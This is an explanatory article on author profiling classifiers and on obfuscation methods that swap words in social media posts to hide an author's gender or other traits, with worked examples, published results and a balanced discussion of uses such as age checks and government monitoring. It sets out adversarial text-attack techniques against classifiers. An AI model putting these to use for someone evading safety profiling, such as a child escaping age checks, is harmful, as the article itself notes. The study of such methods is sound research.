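# Changing words in social media posts to defeat author profiling classifiers

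## What profiling classifiers infer from short posts, and why authors try to stop them

Author profiling means inferring a writer's traits, such as gender, age or location, from their text. The profiler (the person, company or model drawing the inference) usually uses a classifier, a program that takes in text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "female" or "male". These classifiers depend heavily on particular words, so an author who replaces a few of those words can change the label, sometimes without changing what the post means to a human reader. Since about 2016, researchers have written programs called obfuscators that choose the replacements automatically.

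Profiling differs from authorship attribution, which tries to identify the individual who wrote a text. An attribution system chooses among particular candidates and needs samples of each candidate's writing. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) studies attribution, testing how a system assigns texts to users and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some demographic groups. (The rates were similar for men and women.) A profiler needs no candidates and no earlier text by the author, only texts by other people with known traits. The two tasks overlap, since age, region and gender together narrow the pool of people who could have written an anonymous post. But the defences differ, because an author has to shed personal habits to escape attribution but can escape profiling just by no longer writing like a typical member of the group.

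In *User-Centered Security in Natural Language Processing*, Emmery (2023) uses the term "latent information" for what a profiler extracts from a text that was not written to convey it. Besides gender and age, researchers have tried to infer many other attributes. Emmery's list includes personality, education, income, region of origin, political and religious affiliation, and mental health.

### From words to a label

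A simple classifier that labels authors female or male would process the invented post "omg this game is sooo good!!" by first counting its items and ignoring their order, which is why researchers call this representation a bag of words. It then multiplies each item's count by a weight and adds up the results. The program learns these weights in training by adjusting them until its labels fit many texts by authors of known gender as well as possible. Items that women in the training data used more get positive weights, and items that men used more get negative ones.

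| Item | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| omg | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| game | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| sooo | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| ! | 2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| this, is, good | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +1.1 |

Logistic regression, a standard classifier of this type, turns the sum s into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Here p is 0.75, which is above 0.5, so the label is "female". The numbers in the table are made up, but their directions reflect published findings. In *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, Reddy and Knight (2016) found "omg" among the words most associated with women on Twitter and "game" and "dude" among those most associated with men. They also describe stretched spellings and repeated exclamation marks as female-leaning cues.

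If the author replaces "omg" with "wow", which has a weight of zero, the sum falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57, so the label doesn't change. If the author writes "dude" instead, with a weight of −0.7, the sum becomes −0.4 and the probability 0.40, so the label flips. The reader still learns that somebody likes a game. A classifier like this one is linear, which means that each word adds a fixed amount regardless of the words around it. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore easily work out the effect of a replacement, but authors normally don't know them.

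An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where researchers found distortions too small for the eye to notice that made a neural network label a picture of a truck "ostrich" with high confidence. Unlike a small change to a pixel, any change to a word is visible, so work on text only requires that the new version mean the same and read naturally. Formally, given a text x, the obfuscator looks for a text x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where f is the classifier, d measures how far the two texts differ, and ε is the largest difference the author will accept. Most of the difficulty is in defining d, because nobody has an exact measure of sameness of meaning.

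Word embeddings supply a rough one. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for a word, and a program learns it from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that turn up in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

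The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the vectors are (3, 1) for "friend", (2, 1) for "buddy" and (−1, 3) for "burger", the similarity of "friend" and "buddy" is 7 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.99, and that of "friend" and "burger" is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word.

A word's nearest neighbours depend heavily on how its context is defined. When Reddy and Knight used a context extending five words out, the nearest neighbours of "eating" were "eat" and "stomachs", neither of which can replace it in a sentence. Using only the adjacent words gave "staying" and "experiencing", which fit the grammar but not the meaning. Vectors built from grammatical relations between words gave better matches, "devouring" and "consuming". Even with good vectors, a high cosine similarity does not guarantee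 that two words mean the same thing, since "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts.

### How much a post gives away

The strongest cues are often topic words. In the Yelp reviews Reddy and Knight studied, the words most closely tied to women included "hubby", "leggings" and "pedi", and those tied to men included "wifey", "fairways" and "firearms". An author can hardly replace these without changing the subject. Slang ("bruh", "bestie"), stretched spellings ("looooove") and punctuation are easier to change because they affect tone more than content. Emmery also lists emoticons, sentence and word length, and syntax as cues, and argues that users who can't inspect the classifier have no reasonable rule of thumb for defending themselves.

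Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without reading the text. Reddy and Knight split their 945,951 Twitter users and 432,983 Yelp users evenly by gender, so the chance level was 50%. Their word-count classifier, which returned one label per user, was correct for 69.67% of the test users on Twitter and 74.72% on Yelp. Some of the apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels, because the researchers inferred gender from first names and accepted any name that was over 80% male or female among American babies.

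Accuracy is misleading when some labels are much more common than others. If 5% of a network's accounts belong to children under 13, a program that always returns "13 or older" is 95% accurate but finds no children. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, therefore used a score called "lift". For each label they computed F1, which combines the share of that label's predictions that were right with the share of its true cases that the classifier found. They averaged F1 over the labels (macro-F1) and subtracted the score a program would get by always returning the most common label.

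The study used PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments by users who had stated some of their own traits. Its classifiers were deliberately simple. A ready-made embedding model turned each comment into a vector, and logistic regression or a decision tree predicted the trait from that vector. Averaged over the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) tested, the lift was 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for being from the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the four scales of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme.

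On evenly split labels, always guessing the same label gives a macro-F1 of one third, so a lift of 0.25 puts the classifier at about 0.58. That would normally go with an accuracy of around 60%, which is a real but weak signal. The score probably overstates how well the classifier works in general, since Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for promising pairs of subreddit and trait and ran the full evaluation only on those. Results also varied between forums. Introversion was harder to predict in a forum for teenagers, full of slang and short replies, than in political forums, where people argued at length. Forums about feminism gave surprisingly poor predictions of gender. A forum about basic income gave the best predictions overall, partly because people there describe their circumstances and write things like "I'm a single male", which swapping in synonyms won't hide.

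One short post is weak evidence because it holds perhaps a dozen words, most of them with weights near zero. The one or two words that carry weight may be there by accident, since men also write "omg". Over a whole timeline, the accidents tend to cancel and the habits add up. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), logistic regression on words and short word sequences gave the right gender for 89.3% of 3,084 PANDORA users. The gap between 89.3% and 60% is in the expected direction, but it doesn't cleanly measure what a timeline adds, because the features differ and the chance level depends on how many of the 3,084 were men. More extroverted men and younger women were more likely to be misclassified, so some people are harder to profile than others even before they change any words.

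By 2012, Twitter was inferring users' gender from profile features and text to target advertisements, and it reported over 90% accuracy, according to Reddy and Knight. Many of the field's older benchmarks come from shared tasks, in which teams run their programs on the same data. In the 2019 round of PAN, a series on text forensics, teams had to detect bots and infer gender. The best result for telling bots from people in English tweets was 95.95%.

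Profiling also doesn't need much equipment. In 2017, Emmery and two colleagues collected training data by searching social media for users who had stated their gender, and trained a profiler that performed about as well as ones built from carefully annotated data. The whole process took less than 24 hours on a four-core laptop, without tuning. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, gathered more than 850,000 statements by Reddit users about their own age, gender or party. They found that naive Bayes, a simple, decades-old method based on counting, consistently beat the widely used embedding-based model. With large language models, profiling no longer requires a training set. The prompts in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) identified the user only by an X handle or profile link.

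### Profiling in use

The best-documented recent uses are age checks. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that searches posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. If Meta concludes that an account may belong to someone under 13, it deactivates the account until the holder proves otherwise. It moves accounts that seem to belong to teenagers into a restricted mode, even if they list an adult birthday, and says it has moved millions on Instagram. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* points out that the British data regulator classes this method as "profiling".

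Courts and prosecutors are pushing in the same direction. Meta's $18 billion settlement with 48 American states, over claims that it designed its platforms to hook young people, commits it to stronger age checks with regular outside audits. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the settlement also sets goals for the rate at which minors pass as adults. Targeting this error is sensible because overall accuracy reveals little when one label is rare. Besides text, Instagram draws on which posts people like or linger on, who their friends are and what time of day they log in.

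OpenAI runs a similar system on conversations with its chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include the general topics a user talks about, the hours of use and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, describes how anyone the system estimates to be under 18 is automatically placed in the teenage version. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect. An adult wrongly labelled as a minor can correct the mistake by submitting a live selfie or a government ID, which is much more sensitive than the signals used for the prediction.

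Government monitoring is the other large body of recent evidence, though it is less clearly about author profiling. In early 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) invited bids for a contractor to watch social media for threats against the agency. According to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025), ICE asked for counts of negative posts about it, "psychological profiles", and signs that a person has a "proclivity for violence". Identifying such a proclivity is fully trait inference, but the procurement document did not specify how a contractor would do it, and ICE had not awarded the contract at the time. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reported a $5.7 million deal for AI monitoring software that autumn. Much of this monitoring looks for opinions and identities, and disguising an author's age or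 gender does not hide a post's criticism of ICE.

### The case for hiding a trait, and the case against

Reddy and Knight give several reasons why someone might want to defeat a profiler. One is to avoid discrimination in advertising. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Google showed fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs to users profiled as female, and a 2013 study in which advertisements hinting at an arrest record appeared more often for people profiled as black. These studies illustrate what can happen once a company has a profile, however it got one, though they are old and neither involved analysing posts. A more direct reason is to avoid harassment. Some women on online forums try to come across as male, much as women novelists once took men's names. Other people simply dislike being profiled. Reddy and Knight cite survey research from 2015 suggesting that most people who give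 up their data do so because they are resigned to it, not because they think the trade is worthwhile.

Fear of repression also gives people under authoritarian governments an obvious reason to conceal who they are, and one study that Reddy and Knight cite found that users elsewhere, too, share controversial material more readily when anonymous. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued on behalf of three labour unions over the government's surveillance of online speech. Its complaint alleged that the programme had "silenced and frightened both citizens and noncitizens" (EFF, 2025). Femia (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, reports that a federal court refused to dismiss the case in October 2026, a ruling that only lets it proceed. According to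 an ICE document that Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on in December, in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, users can opt out of monitoring by not posting. Obfuscation appeals to people who find that choice unacceptable and want to keep posting while revealing less about themselves.

Profiling also has legitimate uses. Cinus and colleagues call inferring traits an essential step for social research because it lets researchers connect people's online and offline behavior. Emmery, who builds obfuscators, grants that profiling has helped sociolinguists and investigators of fraud, deception and identity theft, and treats it as a clear example of dual use. Obfuscators can also be misused. A tool that hides a dissident's age from a government can also hide a twelve-year-old's age from Instagram, and one that helps a woman pass as a man on a hostile forum can help a swindler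 maintain a false persona.

How much harm obfuscation does depends on what the profiling is used for. Research suffers least, provided few people obfuscate. One of the two tasks that Cinus and colleagues studied was estimating what share of a group belongs to some demographic class, and a few disguised authors would barely change such an estimate unless they were mostly of one kind. Fraud investigators are worse off, because the authors they care about are the ones with a motive to use the tool. The damage to age checks is limited, because replacing words doesn't change a child's friends, photographs or log-in times. For the same reason, replacing words gives a dissident only limited protection when the profiler has more than text.

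## Replacing words that are typical of one group

When text is all a profiler has, an author can swap words typical of their own group for similar words typical of another. Reddy and Knight wrote what they believed to be the first program that does this to defeat a classifier. In *Discovering User Attribute Stylistic Differences via Paraphrasing*, Preotiuc-Pietro, Xu and Ungar (2016) had already looked for phrases that mean the same but are more common in one gender, age group or occupational class, and used them to "translate" tweets from one group's style into another's. They were mainly interested in style and did not test whether the translated tweets could fool a classifier. Reddy and Knight considered using the same database of paraphrases but found that it lacked too many of the misspellings and slang terms that reveal gender.

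Their program has no access to the profiler's classifier. It needs a collection of texts, labelled by gender, that resembles the classifier's training data, and it assumes the classifier works from word counts. The author chooses the label they want to receive, usually the opposite of the true one, though they can also have their own gender exaggerated. The program then goes through the text word by word, treating punctuation marks as words, and uses three scores to decide what to replace.

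### The three scores

The first score measures how typical a word is of each gender. It is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI tends to be exaggerated for rare words, so Reddy and Knight use a normalized version that runs from −1 to 1:

nPMI(f, y) = log [P(f, y) / (P(f) P(y))] / −log P(f, y)

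Here P(f, y) is the probability of the word f and the label y occurring together, and P(f) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. The association score is the difference between a word's values for the two labels:

Assoc(f, y₁) = nPMI(f, y₁) − nPMI(f, y₂)

The program uses this score in place of the classifier's hidden weights. If y₁ is the label the author wants, the program keeps words with positive scores, because they already help, and looks for replacements for words with negative scores.

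The second score, SynSem, is the cosine similarity between the original word and a candidate, using vectors built from grammatical relations in 280 million tweets or 2.2 million Yelp reviews. A candidate is eligible only if its similarity exceeds a threshold, τ (tau), and it is more strongly associated with the wanted label than the original word is. A high τ keeps the new text close to the old one but leaves many words without an eligible candidate.

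The third score, Subst, picks the candidate that best fits the sentence. It comes from Melamud, Levy and Dagan (2015), in *A Simple Word Embedding Model for Lexical Substitution*, who reasoned that a good substitute should resemble the original word and also suit the words around it. In their example, the nearest word to "acquire" is "learn", but "buy" is the better substitute when the thing acquired is a company. Reddy and Knight's version averages the candidate v's similarity to the original word w with its similarity to each word c in the context C, which consists of the two words on either side:

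Subst(v, w, C) = [SynSem(v, w) + Σ Sem(v, c)] / (|C| + 1)

The sum runs over the words in C, and |C| is the number of those words. Sem is also a cosine similarity, but it uses ordinary vectors learned from a five-word window. Reddy and Knight found that these vectors worked better for judging context, probably because the grammar of social media posts is so irregular.

### One tweet through the three steps

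Suppose a woman who wants the label "male" writes "met my friend for lunch". All the numbers in this example are invented. Men and women each wrote half of the words in the labelled texts, and "friend" makes up 0.12% of the women's words and 0.08% of the men's. P(friend, female) is then 0.0006, P(friend, male) is 0.0004 and P(friend) is 0.001. With natural logarithms, the two normalized values are:

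nPMI(friend, male) = log(0.0004 / 0.0005) / −log 0.0004 = −0.0285

nPMI(friend, female) = log(0.0006 / 0.0005) / −log 0.0006 = 0.0246

The association of "friend" with "male" is −0.0285 − 0.0246, or about −0.053, so the program looks for a replacement. If "my" also has a negative score but no candidate similar enough, and the other three words have positive scores, only "friend" can change. The results for its candidates, with τ at 0.8, are as follows.

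| Candidate | Similarity to "friend" | Association with "male" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| bestie | 0.88 | −0.150 | Rejected, more female than "friend" |
| ally | 0.87 | +0.060 | Passes |
| buddy | 0.84 | +0.041 | Passes |
| bro | 0.71 | +0.200 | Rejected, similarity below 0.8 |

In the last step, the similarities of "ally" to "met", "my", "for" and "lunch" are 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so its score is (0.87 + 0.50) / 5, or 0.27. For "buddy", the similarities are 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.36, so its score is (0.84 + 1.21) / 5, or 0.41. "Buddy" scores higher, so the tweet becomes "met my buddy for lunch".

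The association score only decides which candidates are eligible, so it made no difference that "ally" was more typical of men than the other final candidate. A word that is only slightly less typical of women than the original can be chosen. The program also never estimates the label of the whole text, so it replaces every word that has an eligible candidate instead of stopping once it has changed enough.

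Similarity to the original word makes up only a fifth of the score when there are four neighbours. Melamud and colleagues compared this formula with one that gives the original word half the weight. The second formula did better on both of their test sets when the system had to search the whole vocabulary, but slightly worse when it only had to rank substitutes that people had suggested. Preserving meaning therefore depends largely on the threshold, and at a low setting such as 0.5 the context can easily outweigh the original word.

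### From 70% accuracy to 22%

Reddy and Knight tested the program on their Twitter and Yelp users, labelled by first name. They trained the classifier on 45% of the users, calculated the association scores from another 45%, and tested on the remaining 10%, so the obfuscator used none of the classifier's training data. But both samples came from the same collection of American tweets, gathered in July 2013, so they matched about as closely as an author could hope for.

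The published results give the percentage of predictions that matched the label the author wanted. Since there are two labels, subtracting this percentage from 100% gives the classifier's accuracy in predicting the author's true gender. The table shows results for authors who wanted to pass as the opposite gender.

| τ | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: wanted label | Twitter: true label | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: true label |
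|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 30.33% | 69.67% | 0% | 74.72% |
| 0.9 | 2.61% | 37.93% | 62.07% | 0.61% | 38.81% |
| 0.8 | 5.94% | 51.58% | 48.42% | 4.62% | 34.73% |
| 0.5 | 15.23% | 77.82% | 22.18% | 12.74% | 8.13% |

On Twitter, changing about one word in 17 reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to roughly 50%, the level of chance. Changing between one word in seven and one in six made it wrong nearly four times out of five. The second result suits someone who hopes to pass as the other gender, but Reddy and Knight point out that someone who wants to hide their gender should aim for 50%, because labels that are reliably wrong still carry information.

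The program can also raise the classifier's accuracy. When authors asked to have their own gender reinforced, accuracy on Twitter rose to 80.32% at τ = 0.8 and 88.73% at τ = 0.5. This is good evidence that the association scores work as intended, since merely garbling the text would tend to move accuracy towards 50%.

Oddly, changing only 0.61% of the words in the Yelp reviews, at τ = 0.9, lowered accuracy by 36 points, while changing another 4% lowered it by just 4 more. Swaps between "husband" and "wife" might explain the large first drop, since these words probably have very similar vectors and are strong clues to a reviewer's gender. That would also explain why accuracy rose by less than two points at the same threshold when authors wanted to reinforce their gender, because "husband" in a woman's review would then stay unchanged. But Reddy and Knight don't discuss the drop, and it may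 simply be an error in their table.

It is also unclear whether the percentages count sentences, whole posts or users. Reddy and Knight define the task as assigning one label to a user from a collection of that user's writing, and they divide their data by user. However, they also refer to modifying "test sentences", and their examples show predictions for single sentences. The odd Yelp figure makes single sentences unlikely. If accuracy fell by 35.9 points, at least 35.9% of the scored texts must have contained a changed word. Only 0.61% of all words changed, so the average text must have had at least 0.359 / 0.0061 words, or about 59. A text that long could be a single review or everything a user wrote. The same calculation for Twitter gives a minimum of about four words, which is too low to rule out any of the possibilities.

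Disguising a whole timeline takes many more swaps than flipping the label of a short tweet, which can take only one. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, reached 88.0% accuracy with a similar word-count classifier on 14,464 Twitter users, who had written an average of 637 tweets each. Reddy and Knight's classifier reached 69.67%, so it probably had much less text for each label, whether it was scoring single tweets or users with only a few. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how many words a prolific user would have to change.

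### Good swaps and bad ones

Reddy and Knight list 18 examples in which the changes produced the intended label at τ = 0.8, and judge for themselves whether each new version is fluent and similar in meaning. They answer "yes" for eight, "somewhat" for four and "no" for six. The table shows some of the examples.

| Original wording | Replacement | Label before and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
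| Took my friend here | friend → buddy | female → male | Yes |
| food still outstanding | outstanding → amazing | male → female | Yes |
| so excited about tomorrow | excited → pumped, tomorrow → tommorrow | female → male | Yes |
| My wife and I | wife → husband | male → female | Somewhat |
| I like burgers a lot | burgers → paninis | male → female | No |
| I was impressed | was → is | male → female | No |
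| people from Lafayette on twitter | Lafayette → Plano, twitter → tumblr | male → female | No |

The successful swaps mostly involve adjectives, adverbs, slang, spelling and punctuation. Some introduce spelling mistakes, because misspellings such as "tommorrow" and "awsome" are more typical of one gender. The 18 examples don't show how often the program damages a text, since Reddy and Knight chose them by hand from cases where the label flipped. They report that most substitutions left the overall meaning intact, but they call their inspection "perfunctory" and leave a proper test with human judges to future work.

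The bad swaps come largely from the vectors. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg developed the grammar-based type that the program uses and found that it groups words of the same kind. With ordinary vectors, the nearest neighbours of "Florida" included Gainesville, Jacksonville and Tampa, all cities in Florida. With grammar-based vectors, they included Texas, Louisiana and Georgia. Another state's name will fit into almost any sentence about Florida, but the sentence will probably no longer be true. "Plano" for "Lafayette" and "paninis" for "burgers" are the same kind of mistake.

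Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała argue in *Style Obfuscation by Invariance* (2018) that the task itself encourages such changes, because the easiest way to fool a classifier is to replace a strongly gendered word with its counterpart, such as "wife" with "husband". They also cite an obfuscator that made a teenager look like an adult by changing "school" to "wedding". Because the two words in such a pair can have similar vectors, an automatic measure of meaning may show little difference. A man hiding his gender might welcome a false mention of a husband, since it supports the disguise. But Reddy and Knight's program cannot distinguish this change from a harmless swap of adjectives, so the writer would have to check every sentence for false statements.

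### Limits of the method

Because topic words are so hard to replace, Reddy and Knight removed Yelp reviews of businesses whose reviewers were over 80% male or female. They considered it "futile" to disguise such reviews without distorting the message. The Yelp results therefore leave out some of the hardest cases. For a future version, they suggest replacing only adjectives, adverbs, punctuation and the like, or finding a statistical way to recognise words that matter to the meaning. The first option would have prevented the error with paninis but also ruled out "buddy".

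The University of Washington's *Assignment 5* (2022), a homework exercise based on their paper, supplied lists of words common among men and women on Reddit. It also included a classifier that identified a post's author as male or female with about 65% accuracy and its subreddit with about 85%. Students first replaced listed words with random words from the other list, then with similar ones. The second method was supposed to bring gender accuracy close to chance while keeping subreddit accuracy at 79% or more. Keeping the subreddit recognisable is much easier than preserving meaning, since a post about paninis would probably still look like a post about food.

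Another limit is that Reddy and Knight tested only a classifier that uses word counts. Real profilers may also use word pairs, syntax or neural networks. In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021) used language models to propose the replacements. They likewise warn that swapping words may work less well against models that use word order or other deeper features of style.

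In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), models inferred the gender of the applicant, not the author, from recommendation letters with 63% accuracy, even though the researchers had made all names and pronouns female. Masking the words that contributed most to the predictions lowered accuracy only to 60%. Masking a word only removes evidence, whereas replacing "friend" with "buddy" also adds evidence for the other label. This may partly explain why Reddy and Knight could push their classifier's accuracy below chance.

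The program also treats gender as having two values. Reddy and Knight acknowledge that this may not match how people present themselves, but expect most profilers to do the same. This division hides variation within each gender. Bamman and colleagues grouped Twitter users by the words they used and found mostly male and mostly female clusters whose vocabulary sometimes contradicted the overall pattern for that gender. Users whose gender their classifier got wrong also had fewer social ties to people of their own gender. A profiler may already give such users the opposite label, as happened for 30.33% of predictions on Reddy and Knight's unmodified tweets, so they would gain little from the program. Gender can also be correlated with age or race, so replacing words to hide one trait may unintentionally change a profiler's estimate of another.

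The same word can be typical of men in one collection of text and of women in another. "Lol" is among the ten words most typical of men in Reddy and Knight's tweets from 2013, but it was typical of women in the tweets that Bamman and colleagues collected in 2011. A woman using the first collection to pass as a man would keep every "lol", and a classifier trained on the second would count each one as evidence that she is a woman.

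## Fooling a classifier that the author cannot see

Reddy and Knight chose replacement words using scores from the same collection of tweets that trained the classifier. An author hiding from a platform or an advertiser has no such collection and normally can't inspect the classifier. Emmery and colleagues therefore tested whether word changes still work without access to the classifier or its training data.

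Many programs that alter text to fool classifiers need more access to the classifier than a social media author would have. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), doesn't need a classifier's weights, but it must submit many altered versions of a text and get back a label and a confidence score for each. It made between 123 and 166 queries for an average film review of 20 words, and between 3,343 and 4,403 for an average news article of 885 words. A profiler is unlikely to let strangers query its classifier, and even if one did, the author would be sending it the original text along with the altered versions.

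A substitute classifier avoids both problems. The author trains it on whatever labelled text they can find, and the obfuscator tests its changes on this model instead of the target classifier. The changes may transfer, meaning they also fool the target, because two classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn many of the same cues. If women use "omg" more than men in both sets of training data, replacing it should lower the score for "female" in both models.

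### Training a substitute in a day

A practical substitute has to be quick to train on data that is easy to get. Emmery and colleagues used logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words. They weighted these by tf-idf, which favours terms that are frequent in one document but rare in the whole collection. Their labels came mainly from Twitter users' own statements about their gender.

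That collection came from *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter* (Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans, 2017). The researchers searched a week of tweets for phrases such as "I'm a man" and "I'm a girl", found 19,307 accounts, and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each. Many of the matches were not statements about the user. The researchers discarded retweets, which made up 31% of the matches, and tweets containing quotation marks or colons, which often introduce somebody else's words. They also reversed the gender label when the wording suggested the opposite, as in "Don't just assume I'm a guy". This left 6,610 accounts with 16.8 million tweets.

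Two people classified a sample of the profiles by hand to check the automatic labels. The labels matched theirs for 80.6% of the profiles before filtering and 90.0% afterwards, so perhaps one label in ten was still wrong. The researchers also deleted the tweets that had matched the search, because a classifier might otherwise have learned to rely almost entirely on phrases like "I'm a girl". The download took about 21 hours, and preparing the text took another three.

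Emmery reports that a later repetition gave similar results for several traits, so an author who wants to hide their age could probably build a substitute classifier in the same way. But the obfuscation experiment covered only gender. Emmery and colleagues assume that the method would also work for other traits because profilers usually use similar models for all of them.

### Deleting words to find the revealing ones

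The author gives the program a document D and its true label, y. To find out which words give the label away, the program deletes each word in turn and runs the substitute on what remains. The omission score is the resulting drop in the substitute's score for the true label:

omission score of w = o(D) − o(D without w)

Here o is the substitute's score for y. The author of the earlier invented post, "omg this game is sooo good!!", is a woman. With the same made-up weights, the contributions add up to 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for "female".

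| Deleted item | Remaining sum | Probability of "female" | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| omg | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| sooo | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| one ! | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| this, is or good | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| game | 1.7 | 0.85 | −0.6 |

The program starts with "omg", which has the highest score. It does not need to replace "game", because deleting that word makes the post look more female.

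In this example the omission scores equal the weights, so deleting words adds no information. The scores are more useful when the classifier also counts word pairs, as the real substitute did. Deleting "this" from the post removes the pairs "omg this" and "this game" and creates the pair "omg game", and the omission score measures the combined effect. Omission scores also work for neural networks, whose weights don't correspond to individual words.

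Sometimes deleting a word is enough to change the label. TextFooler then adds the rise in the other label's score to the drop in the original label's score, which moves the word up the ranking. For the shorter post "omg this game", the probability of "female" is 0.55 with "omg" and 0.35 without it. "Female" falls by about 0.20 and "male" rises by the same amount, for a total of about 0.39 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. In Emmery and colleagues' printed formula, the second term has the opposite sign. Because the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, the terms would cancel, and the most revealing words would all score zero. The sign is probably a misprint, since the researchers based their program on TextFooler's code.

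The ranking makes the attack much more effective. Jin and colleagues reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% when they used the ranking, but only to 68.3% when they replaced the same share of words in random order.

### Replacing words until the label changes

The program works down the ranked list. For each word, it collects candidate replacements, puts each one into the document and runs the substitute classifier on the result. If a candidate changes the predicted label, the program stops and returns that version. Otherwise, it keeps a candidate that lowers the score for the true label, if there is one, and moves on to the next word. If it reaches the end of the list without changing the predicted label, it returns the document with the replacements it has made.

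Suppose the best candidate for "omg" is again "wow", which leaves the sum at 0.3 and the label at "female". The program then moves on to "sooo". If "very" has a weight of −0.1, replacing "sooo" with it brings the sum to −0.3. The label is now "male", so the program stops and returns "wow this game is very good!!" without changing the exclamation marks. Reddy and Knight's program did not stop when the label changed.

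The program can also run two checks on the candidates before it tries them. The first removes any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. The second compares the text before and after the change, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into a single vector. TextFooler rejects a candidate if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold. If several of the remaining candidates would change the label, the program picks the one with the highest similarity.

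### Three sources of candidates

Emmery and colleagues compared three ways of finding candidate replacements. TextFooler's own method, much like Reddy and Knight's program, looks for words whose vectors are closest to that of the original word. It takes up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Its vectors have been adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls known synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. This makes it less likely that words like "good" and "bad" have similar vectors just because they occur in similar contexts.

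But each word has the same vector in every sentence, so its neighbours may belong to the wrong sense. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money. The two words can be related in the context of evidence, but not here. In another sentence, it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb and the part-of-speech check missed the difference.

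The second method uses BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The program masks the original word and takes BERT's ten most likely predictions as candidates. The candidates usually fit the sentence, but BERT has no information about the word it is replacing. In "I need another ___", the missing word could be "job", "drink" or "holiday". Errors can also build up, because each replacement becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

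Leaving the word visible doesn't solve this. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, found that BERT then gives about 99.99% of the probability to the original word, which makes the ranking of the remaining words unreliable. They instead hid the word partly, by setting a random portion of the numbers in its vector to zero (dropout) before BERT processed the sentence. With a dropout rate of 0.3, some information about the original word remains, but BERT also has to rely on the context.

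Their main example is a sentence about a wine that is "too strong to drink".

| Treatment of "strong" | BERT's candidates |
|---|---|
| Visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| Masked | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| Partly hidden by dropout | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

"Powerful" and "potent" are good substitutes, but "tough" is not, so the candidates still need ranking. BERT computes a vector for every word that depends on the rest of the sentence. The ranking compares these vectors before and after a replacement:

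SIM(D, D′) = Σ wᵢ × cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the vectors of the i-th word in the old and new versions, and wᵢ reflects how strongly BERT's attention links that word to the replaced one. In the wine sentence, "powerful" scores 0.93, "tough" 0.92 and "hot" 0.86. The ranking improves the results more than dropout does. On a standard test, the top choice of Zhou and colleagues' method matched a word people had suggested in 51.1% of cases. This fell to 43.3% when they masked the word completely but kept the ranking, and to 13.1% when they kept dropout but removed the ranking.

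Emmery and colleagues used this ranking for both kinds of BERT candidates, which may be why the two performed so similarly. The excerpts below show how each method changed real tweets with the checks turned off.

| Original | Embedding neighbours | Masked BERT | Dropout BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready to go home already | loan to go houses already | ready to go on already | ready to go somewhere already |
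| i need another job asap | i should another labour asap | i need another guy man | i need another position vs |
| does this guy have anything better to do? | does this boyfriend have anything best to do? | does this book have anything else to do? | does this kid have anything less to do? |

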